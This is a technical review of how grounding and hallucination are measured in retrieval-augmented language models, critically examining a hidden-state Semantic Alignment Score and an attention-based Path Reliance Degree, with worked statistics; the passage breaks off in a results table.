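# Measuring whether language-model answers are grounded in retrieved evidence, and whether drift in hidden states predicts hallucination

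## Retrieved evidence, hidden states and the meaning of grounding

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents or facts from outside a language model and adds them to the prompt before the model answers a question. The aim is to make the answer depend more on this retrieved evidence and less on parametric knowledge, which the model stored in its weights during training. Researchers call an answer grounded when it is based on the evidence. A grounding score is a number meant to measure how grounded an answer is, and many such scores are calculated from hidden states, the vectors a model produces as it processes text.

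Grounding can fail even when the prompt contains the information the model needs. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, a two-step question: which role does the singer who recorded "May We All" with Florida Georgia Line play in the film *Country Strong*? They included both supporting and irrelevant passages in the prompt. The model correctly identified the singer as Tim McGraw and stated that he appears in the film, but its final answer was "Tim McGraw" instead of the character's name, James Canter. Guo and colleagues then changed how strongly the model's attention linked the question, the passages and the answer, without changing the weights or the passages, and the model answered "James Canter". Across 667 questions with mixed passages, this change raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6%,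 so most of the failures remained.

Some errors are simpler. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) includes a case in which a model took two numbers from the context and added them incorrectly. Stronger models may misread less. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which covers thirteen models including GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.6, reports that the main weakness is in retrieving the evidence. Most hidden-state research uses open-weight models about the size of those Guo and colleagues tested, because the method needs access to the model's internals.

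Graph-based RAG retrieves evidence from a knowledge graph, a database of facts, rather than from prose. Each fact is a triple made up of a subject, a relation and an object. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) give the model a list of triples, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001", along with the question, and instruct it to return only the answer. They argue that triples are harder to use than passages because a list states each fact once, without the surrounding text that connects facts and often repeats them. This is plausible, but their experiments use only triples, so they do not test the comparison.

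### Faithful, correct, hallucinated

An answer is faithful if the retrieved evidence supports it, whether or not the evidence is true. It is correct if it agrees with the reference answer, whatever the model based it on. An answer can easily be one without being the other. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a question, edit one assertion in the evidence so that it supports a chosen wrong answer, and count how often a model abandons an answer it got right without retrieval. The new answer is faithful but incorrect, so a perfect measure of faithfulness would score it highly.

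*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model instructed to answer only from the context. It was right 83.7% of the time without any context, and about six points less often with the clean passages the retriever found. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without the passages and "Not enough information" with them. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. The run without context necessarily used a different instruction, so the six-point drop is not a clean measure of the effect of retrieval. The abstentions are easier to interpret. They are faithful to the context, but they are all marked as errors when compared with the reference answer.

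In the reverse case, a model answers correctly from memory when the passages don't contain the answer. But not every unfaithful answer comes from memory. *MemoReason* (2026) found that models did worse on documents in which fictitious entities had replaced familiar ones, so familiarity affected how well they read. Yet when they failed, they rarely gave the real-world answer to the original question.

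Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several of these cases. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers on text models with the word in their titles, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They found that 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. They favour limiting the word to confident errors, which excludes "I don't know". Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so.

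Some definitions are broader. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts a factually correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives an example that definitions classify differently. The prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is factually correct but conflicts with the prompt, so whether it is a hallucination depends on whether the labeller judges it against the real world or the prompt.

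This matters for any detector because its training or scoring depends on someone's labels. RAGTruth is a collection of RAG answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinated spans, and Kim and colleagues class its definition of hallucination as "unfaithful". *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) and *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) both test their detectors on it. Li and colleagues instead test correctness, by comparing the model's answer with a reference answer using exact match or partial word overlap. A good result on one kind of label is weak evidence of a good result on the other. Furumai and colleagues warn that their detector does not guarantee factual correctness, and that it may flag useful information because the documents do not contain it.

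A hallucination detector can also appear to perform well by flagging answers in which the model already admits uncertainty. Kim and colleagues re-ran 14 published methods on questions without retrieved documents. In one of their two set-ups, the uncertainty-based detectors gave an average hallucination score of 0.61 to questions on which the model admitted uncertainty, compared with 0.54 and 0.43 for two kinds of confident error.

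### Inside the model

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3 8B. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. A layer does not replace this vector. It adds to it, and the running total that passes up through the stack is the residual stream. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, slightly simplified, layer *l* makes two additions:

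*x*(mid) = *x*(*l*−1) + the outputs of the attention heads

*x*(*l*) = *x*(mid) + the output of the feed-forward layer

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one to that token and the ones before it, then adds a transformed mixture of their states to the token's own state. A name in a retrieved passage can reach the model's answer this way. Some heads, which Sun and colleagues call copying heads, mostly carry over what they attend to.

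The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It compares the token's current state with a large set of learned key vectors and adds the value vector paired with each key, weighted by how well the key matches the state. Much research treats these layers as the place where a model stores facts, so researchers often say, as shorthand, that attention supplies the evidence and feed-forward layers supply parametric knowledge. This shorthand is useful but rough, and Sun and colleagues describe the scores they build on it as proxies.

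Attention alone is not enough to tell whether an answer is grounded. Sun and colleagues examined answers in which Llama-2 7B had hallucinated and found that in 77.5% of them, attention was focused on the part of the document that GPT-4o judged to be the right one. They interpret this to mean that the model usually found the information but lost it later. If so, the failure should leave a trace in the hidden states.

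A hidden state is not readable as it stands. At the top of the stack the model normalises the last state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same operation to a state from lower down:

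LogitLens(*x*) = LayerNorm(*x*) · *W*

where *W* is the unembedding matrix. The result, after softmax, is a distribution over words that shows roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. One could use it to ask at which layer "Tim" overtakes "James" in the example above. The readings are less dependable low in the stack, since training fitted the matrix to the last layer only.

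### Cosine similarity and four kinds of drift

The usual way to compare two hidden states is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. If *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If *b* is (−4, 3) instead, the dot product and the similarity are both zero. If *b* is (6, 8), the similarity is 1, because *b* points the same way as *a* and cosine ignores length. The lowest possible value is −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions. The Semantic Alignment Score of Li and colleagues, for example, is an average of cosines between the hidden states of an answer and those of the retrieved triples.

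Drift is the movement of hidden states away from a reference point. The literature uses at least four different reference points, so the term means little unless the reference point is named.

| Reference point | States under comparison | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| The retrieved evidence | An answer token and a fact or passage from the prompt | The text |
| An earlier layer | One token at two depths in the same run | The layer |
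| The same model without the added context | One answer token, with and without the documents in the prompt | The prompt |
| The model before fine-tuning (further training) | One token in the same text, under old and new weights | The weights |

These are different quantities, and they can even have opposite meanings. Li and colleagues treat distance from the retrieved triples as a warning that the answer may be drifting toward parametric memory. Furumai and colleagues feed an already written answer through a model (teacher forcing) twice, once with the documents and once without, and subtract one set of hidden states from the other. They treat movement as a sign of faithfulness, because they expect the hidden states of faithful tokens to shift coherently when the documents are added, and those of hallucinated tokens to shift less or less coherently.

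A two-dimensional example shows that drift from the no-document state and alignment with the evidence are different measures. Suppose the state of an answer token without documents is (1, 0) and the evidence points along (0, 1). Adding the documents might move the token's state to (0.6, 0.8) or to (0.6, −0.8). Both have a cosine of 0.6 with the starting state, so the drift is identical, but the cosine with the evidence is 0.8 in the first case and −0.8 in the second. Neither cosine measures how the state changed from layer to layer, and a large change between layers may be ordinary computation. Fine-tuning can also move the states of both right and wrong answers. Each of these movements has to be tested separately as a predictor of error, because a result for one does not carry over to the others.

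### AUROC, average precision and effect size

A detector gives each answer, or each token, a suspicion score. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated item above a random good one; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Some papers call this AUC. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.8 and 0.4, and four good ones score 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes eight pairs of one hallucinated and one good answer. The hallucinated answer scores higher in six, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75.

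Average precision is the mean of a series of shares taken from the same ranking. Going down from the top, one records at each hallucinated answer the share of answers so far that are hallucinated. Here the hallucinated answers are in second and third place, so the shares are 1/2 and 2/3, and average precision is 0.58. Replacing each good answer with ten copies that have the same score leaves AUROC at 0.75 but lowers average precision to 0.13, because ten good answers now rank above the first hallucinated one. Random guessing gives an average precision about equal to the share of hallucinated answers in the dataset, so an average precision is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

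A detector can have a high AUROC but a much lower average precision. Furumai and colleagues compared methods token by token on RAGTruth with Llama-3.1 8B. SAPLMA, an older method that trains a small classifier (a probe) on hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.888 and an average precision of 0.389. A baseline no better than guessing had an average precision of 0.048, which suggests that only about one token in twenty was hallucinated. A reader who saw only the AUROC would expect far fewer false alarms than the detector produces.

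Cohen's *d* measures effect size as the difference between the mean scores of good and hallucinated answers, divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Unlike the statistical significance indicated by a *p*-value, *d* does not systematically increase with sample size. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' scores overlap heavily. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 0.60 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.66. Li and colleagues report similar figures for the Semantic Alignment Score on Llama-2 7B, with a *d* of 0.60 between truthful and hallucinated answers and an AUROC of 0.63 for a detector that uses the score alone.

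## How the Semantic Alignment Score compares an answer with retrieved facts

The Semantic Alignment Score (SAS), which Li and colleagues designed for graph-based RAG, measures drift from the retrieved triples. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the hidden state *h*(*t*) of each answer token *t* from a layer near the top of the model.
2. Write each comparison triple *i* as a line of text, run it through the same model by itself, and average the hidden states of its *n* tokens: *g*(*i*) = (*s*(1) + … + *s*(*n*)) / *n*
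3. Calculate the cosine between *h*(*t*) and every *g*(*i*), and keep the highest: SAS(*t*) = max over *i* of cos(*h*(*t*), *g*(*i*))
4. Average over the *T* tokens of the answer: SAS = (SAS(1) + … + SAS(*T*)) / *T*

The result could range from −1 to 1, but Li and colleagues restrict it to between 0 and 1. On Llama-2 7B the median was 0.374. They present the score as a check on the feed-forward layers, but attention heads also add to the hidden state, so one cannot tell from a low score which of the two caused it.

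Suppose an answer has two tokens and there are two triples to compare it with:

| | Triple 1 | Triple 2 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer token | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Second answer token | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The score is (0.45 + 0.35)/2 = 0.40. We then add a third triple that is unrelated to the question but has a cosine of 0.50 with the second token and a low one with the first. The score rises to (0.45 + 0.50)/2 = 0.475, although the answer is the same and no better supported.

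Because the score uses each token's highest cosine with any triple, adding a triple can raise the score but never lower it, so longer lists tend to produce higher scores. If the cosines with unrelated triples were independent and normally distributed, with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.05, the highest of five would average about 0.36 and the highest of twenty about 0.39. Each token can also take its maximum from a different triple, so an answer that wrongly combines parts of two facts may score as well as one that repeats a single fact correctly.

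### Choosing the triples requires the reference answer

Li and colleagues tested the score on MetaQA, a set of questions about films, using only those whose answer is one link away from an entity in the question. Each question comes with a subgraph, an already retrieved portion of the knowledge graph. The researchers cut each subgraph to 20 triples in two stages.

In the first stage, they search for the shortest paths between the entities in the question and the entities in the reference answer, going up to three links deep, and keep every triple on those paths. For their example question, "What genre is the movie Titanic?", with the answer "Romance", the path is the single triple "Titanic hasGenre Romance". In the second stage, they collect the triples that touch an entity on a path and rank them by connectivity:

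score = 3 × (touches a path entity) + 2 × (touches a question entity) + 2 × (touches an answer entity)

Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if not. Path triples typically take two to four of the list's 20 places, and the highest-scoring neighbours fill the rest. If there are too few triples, the procedure repeats some of them. Repeats cannot change a maximum, so a question about an obscure film effectively has a shorter list and probably a lower score.

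On these one-link questions, the ranking gives every neighbour the same score. The only entities on the path are the question and answer entities, so each neighbour gets five points, three for touching the path and two for touching one of its ends. The paper's worked example does not follow this formula, since it gives "Romance isGenreOf Notebook" two points although Romance is on the path. The paper also describes the comparison set in two ways. The main text starts from the path triples and expands outward, while the appendix leaves the path triples out of the expanded set. On a one-link question, the path triple is the fact that states the answer, so leaving it out would remove the answer's main support from the comparison.

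A more serious problem is that the search for shortest paths starts from the reference answer, which a deployed system does not have. The reference answer also determines the prompt, since the model receives the same 20 triples, selected to always include the facts leading to that answer. Li and colleagues' detector combines SAS with other features. Two of its inputs depend on the reference answer, and so do its training labels. Their claim that the detector works "without requiring any labeled answers" is therefore true only in the narrow sense that the reference answer is not itself an input.

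SAS could work without the reference answer by comparing each answer token with every triple the retriever returned, since taking the maximum does not require a path. But a real retriever's list would sometimes lack the answer and contain more irrelevant triples, which could raise a wrong answer's score, as in the example above. The published results do not cover that case.

### The Path Reliance Degree

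The companion score, the Path Reliance Degree (PRD), uses attention rather than hidden states. It is the attention that answer tokens give to the tokens of the shortest-path triples, minus the attention they give to all other tokens:

PRD = average over layers, heads and answer tokens of [*a*(path) − *a*(other)]

Here *a*(path) is the sum of one head's attention weights on path tokens, and *a*(other) is the sum on all other tokens. The weights sum to one, so if a share *p* of the attention goes to the path, PRD is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. A model that gives the path 60% of its attention has a PRD of 0.2.

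Li and colleagues interpret a high PRD as a warning sign that a model may have fixed on a familiar-looking part of the evidence and skipped steps of the reasoning. That could well happen with a multi-step question. But a one-link question has no steps to skip, and the path triple is exactly what the model should attend to, so it is hard to see why attending to it would lead to errors. In their tests, PRD differed only slightly between truthful and hallucinated answers.

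The reported median PRD on Llama-2 7B, 0.727, is also puzzling. It implies that about 86% of all attention went to path tokens, which make up a small part of the prompt. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that in the same model, from the third layer up, attention is concentrated on the first token in the text and the first full stop or line break. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) likewise reports that the opening tokens receive far more attention than the rest in most layers. In the prompts that Li and colleagues used, the opening token belongs to the instructions and a line break separates one triple from the next, so neither is a path token. Perhaps they left such tokens out and rescaled the remaining weights, but the published formula does not include that step.

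PRD depends on the reference answer even more than SAS does, because without the answer there is no path. Using a path to the model's own answer instead would give a different measure. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to triples without any path. It averages the attention from the response to every entity and relation in the retrieved graph, separately for each layer and head. It then adds the cosine between each relation and the question, taken from a separate embedding model, and feeds all these values to a graph neural network. The network needs hand-labelled responses for training, but no reference answer after that.

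### Vectors in a narrow cone

Even with a perfect list of triples, interpreting SAS would depend on what a cosine between two hidden states means. A cosine of zero would mean "unrelated" if hidden states pointed evenly in all directions. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2 7B, the cosines of random pairs would then centre on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, and a cosine of 0.37 would be overwhelming evidence of a relationship.

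Hidden states are unevenly spread in direction, a property known as anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in three early language models. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, which means the vectors occupy a narrow cone. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the centre of the word vectors in GPT-2's last layer is about three times as far from the origin as a typical word vector is from the centre, so the vectors all lie in much the same direction from the origin. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds that the cosines typical of such models would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the vectors were evenly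 spread.

The starting level of cosine similarity varies with the model and how it is measured. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine between different prompts of around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model but 0.8 for Pythia. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports 0.47 between random sentences for Mistral-7B and 0.57 for Qwen2.5-7B. A median SAS of 0.374 might therefore reflect some alignment with the triples or none.

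A direction shared by all states compresses the cosine scale. For example, in the vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), the third number is common to all states and the first two represent the content. The contents are unrelated, with a cosine of zero, but the cosine of the full vectors is 4/5 = 0.8. If the contents are opposites, as in (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 2), the cosine of the full vectors is still 3/5 = 0.6. The range from opposite to identical content therefore fits between 0.6 and 1.

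This alone need not harm a detector, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which is unchanged in the example. The order changes only if the shared part is larger for some tokens or triples than for others. However, the effect weakens any claim based on the size of the score, such as the statement by Li and colleagues that values closer to 1 indicate stronger grounding.

### A few dominant dimensions

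In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into the contribution of each dimension and found that between one and five of the 768 dimensions dominated it in the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They then removed the top dimension and checked whether the remaining 767 gave similar cosines for the same pairs of words. In BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, so the removed dimension had almost entirely determined which words counted as similar.

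Setting those dimensions to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predicted next words. The dimensions responded mostly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Cosine similarity can therefore mainly reflect punctuation and position, even when the model's predictions barely depend on those dimensions.

The models in that study are small and old, but Llama-2 7B has an extreme version of the problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that two of its dimensions reach values of up to about 2,600 at the first token, compared with a typical value of 0.2. These values stay nearly constant from layer 2 to layer 30 and then shrink. SAS excludes only padding from its average, so the first token of each triple is included. In a triple of ten tokens, one value of 2,600 contributes 260 to the average, far more than everything else combined. Any two triples averaged this way would have a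 cosine of about 0.99, whatever facts they contain.

Whether this affected the published scores depends on the layer, which Li and colleagues describe only as a top layer just before the output. The median SAS of 0.374 suggests that it did not, at least not fully. An ordinary answer token has small values in those two dimensions, so its cosine with such an average would be close to zero. But recomputing the score a few layers lower could give a very different result.

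### Corrections for the shared direction

The simplest remedy is to subtract a baseline. Ethayarajh subtracts the average cosine between random words in the same layer, so a raw 0.95 counts as low if random words average 0.99. A baseline for SAS would also have to take the maximum, and could be computed by scoring each answer against 20 triples from unrelated questions. Li and colleagues apply no such correction. They scale every vector to length one, but this doesn't change the cosine.

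Centring subtracts the average vector from every state before taking cosines. In *Ablating Archetypes*, a 2026 study of how stable a model's learned features are, centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres in the small model Pythia-160m from 0.362 to 0.002. It probably matters more for averaged vectors than for single tokens. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured overlap between languages in 21 models, with and without centring. Centring changed the result by at most 0.010 for single-token states and by up to 0.127 for averaged sentence vectors. SAS compares a single-token state with an averaged triple.

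Centring does not reduce the influence of dimensions that vary a lot. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Standardising, which also divides each dimension by its standard deviation so that all dimensions count equally, worked best. Another option is to compare the rank order of the entries instead of their values. Parupudi tested 19 models on seven sets of sentence pairs. On the nine models with the most concentrated variance, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, comparing ranks gave a rank correlation with human labels 0.053 higher than cosine did. Removing the ten strongest directions raised cosine's average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions had little effect.

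These corrections can also remove useful information. Parupudi found that removing the strongest directions made cosine slightly worse on the ten models with well-spread vectors. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that correcting one shared direction gave small, reliable gains in models where that direction is large, but that whitening, which evens out the variance in all directions, made every model worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares a model's representations of demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the correlation over all pairs from 0.185 to 0.301 but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested, and the study needed those within-type comparisons. A more even spread of vectors does not guarantee a better detector, so a corrected SAS would need its own test against labelled answers.

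### Copied words and triples encoded alone

Shared words are one source of distortion that would remain even in a perfectly even space. Ethayarajh found that the same word in two contexts has more similar states than two different words do, although the similarity declines in the upper layers. An answer that copies a name from the evidence is therefore likely to match any triple containing that name. In the earlier example, a model answered "Tim McGraw" when asked for the name of his character. If the evidence had been a list of triples, several would have included McGraw, and the wrong answer might have scored as high as the right one.

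Cosine can also miss small changes that reverse the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, a model that turns sentences into vectors. Two long sentences that differ only in "may be available" and "may very well be available" have a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raises it to 0.98. Word frequency may matter too. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) showed that cosines from BERT understate the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgement. If the same holds in Llama-2, an answer such as "drama" would tend to score lower than a rare surname with equally good support.

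The choice of a top layer is questionable too. Li and colleagues say they chose it to preserve meaning and avoid distortion from text generation. But *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) found that in models that predict the next word, states in higher layers hold less information about the current token and more about the next one. Near the top, an answer token's state may therefore reflect what follows the token more than the token itself.

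Finally, the model encodes each triple alone, outside the prompt. In a left-to-right model, a token's state cannot depend on later tokens, so "Titanic directedBy James Cameron" and "Titanic hasGenre Romance" have identical states for "Titanic", and both averages include them. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, showed that averaging makes texts with similar openings look too much alike. They gave the model the text twice and averaged only the second copy, whose early tokens can depend on the whole first copy. Without further training, this raised Mistral-7B's average score on a set of embedding tasks by nearly 10 points, and it also helped Llama-2 7B.

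Repetition would produce better vectors for the triples, but not the states the model had when it answered. Those states are available from the triples' tokens in the prompt, and ReDeEP's External Context Score uses the equivalent states for documents. A triple's state in the prompt depends on the instructions and the triples listed before it, and comes from the run in which the answer tokens could attend to that triple.

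## Testing the Semantic Alignment Score against exact-match labels

To find out whether SAS separates good answers from bad ones, Li and colleagues needed a label for every answer. Their program extracts the answer from the model's output, strips articles, punctuation and descriptive phrases, and compares the remaining words with the reference answer. It labels the answer truthful if the two match exactly (exact match, or EM) or if their F1, a measure of word overlap, is at least 0.3. All other answers count as hallucinated. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. It simplifies to:

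F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

An exact match has an F1 of 1, so the rule is a single low threshold on F1. When both texts have two words, one shared word is enough for an F1 of 0.5. When Li and colleagues describe their detector, they mention only exact match, which would be a much stricter label.

Five examples show that the rule can err in both directions. Three come from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors. The answer about Pitt comes from *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025), which also uses MetaQA. The Dourif example is invented.

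| Reference | Answer | F1 | Label | Actual status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 2/4 = 0.50 | Truthful | Wrong |
| Brad Pitt | Brad Dourif | 2/4 = 0.50 | Truthful | Wrong |
| Brad Pitt | Pitt is the actor in question | 2/7 = 0.29 | Hallucinated | Correct |
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | 2/13 = 0.15 | Hallucinated | Correct |
| Relief (on a topographic map) | Elevation | 0 | Hallucinated | Acceptable |

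When the reference is a single word, an answer that contains it passes with up to five words and fails with more. Li and colleagues tell the model to return only the answer entities, which should make wordy answers rare. But a wrong name that shares a word with the right one can still pass, and a film database contains many people with the same first name and many sequels with similar titles.

Lists cause a different problem, because an answer can pass even if one of its items is unsupported. *Domain Specific Question Answering Over Knowledge Graphs* (2023) notes that most MetaQA questions have several answers. In an example from *KG-GPT* (2023), the question is which films Brigitte Nielsen appears in, and the retrieved triples include *Cobra* and *Red Sonja*. Suppose a model answers "Cobra, Red Sonja, Titanic". If the program pools the references into one text, F1 is 6/7, or 0.86. If it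 compares the answer with each reference separately and keeps the best score, F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. The answer passes under both methods, although the triples don't include *Titanic*.

Li and colleagues do not say which method they used, and the choice matters for longer lists. Suppose a question has *k* correct answers of two words each, with no words in common. With separate references, a complete and correct list has an F1 of 2/(*k* + 1), so it fails when *k* is six or more. With pooled references, the complete list passes, but a model that names only one correct answer gets 2/(*k* + 1) and also fails when *k* is six or more. The label therefore depends partly on how many items the model lists, not only on whether they are correct.

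The reference answers can also be wrong. Gao, Fodor and Kifer (2019), in *Querying Knowledge via Multi-Hop English Questions*, found wrong reference answers for 21% of MetaQA's two-link test questions and 56% of its three-link ones. Most of the errors arose because the dataset's designers had linked facts about different films that share a title, such as the three called *Jane Eyre*. Li and colleagues used one-link questions, which need no such linking, so their reference answers are probably more accurate, but Gao and colleagues did not check them.

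### Agreement with the reference and dependence on the evidence

Even a perfect comparison with the reference answer would measure only whether an answer is correct, not whether it is faithful to the retrieved evidence. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for businesses, scores correctness and faithfulness separately for this reason. So does *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), which includes a human analysis of 1,800 model responses. An answer can be correct or incorrect, and either faithful or unfaithful, which gives four cases. One MetaQA question asks what type of film *Six Shooter* is, and the reference answer is "Short".

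| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The prompt includes "Six Shooter has_genre Short" and the model answers "Short". Label: truthful | The prompt includes a false triple, "Six Shooter has_genre Western", and the model answers "Western". Label: hallucinated |
| **Unfaithful** | The prompt includes no genre for the film and the model answers "Short" from memory. Label: truthful | The prompt includes no genre for the film and the model answers "Western". Label: hallucinated |

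The label is the same in both rows, so exact match cannot tell a faithful answer from an unfaithful one.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, two of these cases should rarely occur. The prompt always includes the triples that lead to the reference answer, so the evidence supports every correct answer. This makes correctness a better stand-in for faithfulness on MetaQA than it would be with a real retriever. However, a model can give a supported answer without using the evidence. A model that answers "Short" from memory falls into the same cell and gets the same label as one that reads the triples.

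Models know many of these films already. In *keqing* (2024), a study of question answering over knowledge graphs, a ChatGPT baseline answered 61.9% of MetaQA's one-link questions correctly. Llama-2 7B, a smaller model, presumably knows fewer of the answers, but probably enough to affect this test. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a related problem in document search. It measures how closely reasoning follows retrieved information in models trained with rewards for correct final answers. One of them, Search-R1, scored only 0.564 out of 1 on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions.

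When the model's parametric memory and the retrieved triples give the same answer, the exact-match label cannot confirm that a low SAS means drift toward that memory. The experiment can still show whether alignment with the triples is associated with correct answers.

### Alignment and path reliance in 5,000 answers

Li and colleagues first examined 5,000 answers by Llama-2 7B to one-link questions from MetaQA's development set. Truthful answers had a higher SAS than hallucinated ones (effect size *d* = 0.60) and a slightly lower PRD (*d* = −0.18). Both differences are statistically significant (*p* ≈ 10⁻²⁷ for SAS and 0.0009 for PRD).

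The correlation between SAS and the label was only 0.15, which means that SAS accounts for about 2% of the variation in the labels. This looks much weaker than a medium effect size, but the two figures describe the same difference. Correlation with a yes-or-no label depends on how common each label is:

*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)))

Here *p* is the share of hallucinated answers. The published test statistics imply that about 360 of the 5,000 answers, or 7%, were hallucinated. With *d* = 0.60, this gives *r* = 0.15. If half the answers had been hallucinated, the same *d* would have given *r* = 0.29, so the correlation is low partly because hallucinations were rare. The low correlation still matters for anyone who wants to use the score, because with so few hallucinations, most answers below any reasonable cut-off would be truthful.

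PRD has a correlation of −0.047 with the label. An effect size of −0.18 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

### The four quadrants

Li and colleagues then split the answers at the median of each score and calculated the hallucination rate in each of the four groups:

| | Low PRD | High PRD |
|---|---|---|
| **High SAS** | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| **Low SAS** | 22.2% | 10.9% |

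Low alignment is associated with more errors in both columns. The path-reliance result is less consistent. High PRD is associated with nearly twice as many hallucinations among well-aligned answers, as Li and colleagues predicted, but with half as many among poorly aligned ones. They call the second result counterintuitive and suggest that spreading attention widely without absorbing the evidence is worse than focusing it on the path.

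The scores don't fit that explanation well. The average PRD was 0.707 in the worst group and 0.754 in the group next to it, which correspond to 85% and 88% of attention on the path triples under the published formula. Neither group spread its attention widely, and a gap of two or three percentage points seems too small to explain a doubling of the error rate. A simpler explanation is that attending to the path triple usually helps on a one-link question.

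Whether high PRD goes with more errors overall depends on how many answers each group contains, which Li and colleagues do not report. Because the groups come from median splits, the high–high and low–low groups must be the same size, and so must the two mixed groups. If all four are equal, the hallucination rate is 10.2% for high PRD and 13.6% for low PRD, the opposite of the general claim. The claim would hold only if the high–high and low–low groups each contained less than 16% of the answers. The correlation between SAS and PRD is −0.26, so each of these two groups would contain about 21% if the scores roughly follow bell curves. On that estimate, low-PRD answers still have the higher hallucination rate, 12.2% against 10.3%.

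The difference in means is in the opposite direction, so high PRD does not reliably indicate error in these data. The advantage of high SAS is more robust because it holds for any group sizes.

The published figures are also inconsistent. The test statistics imply an average rate of 7%, but the four groups' rates must average at least about 8% whatever the group sizes, and they average 11% with the estimated sizes. The two analyses may have used different labels or different sets of answers.

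### The detector and its surface cues

Li and colleagues trained the detector on 80% of 37,500 questions from the training set, used the other 20% for validation, and tested it on all 9,947 test questions. The detector is an XGBoost classifier, which combines many small decision trees. Its inputs are SAS, PRD, and six surface cues taken from the answer text alone: length, repetition, average word length, the share of unique words, whether the "ans:" prefix is present, and the number of commas and question marks. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B.

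| Features | Llama-2 7B: AUROC | Llama-2 7B: recall | Qwen2.5-7B: AUROC | Qwen2.5-7B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRD | 0.550 | 0.476 | 0.507 | 0.677 |
| SAS | 0.632 | 0.729 | 0.633 | 0.653 |
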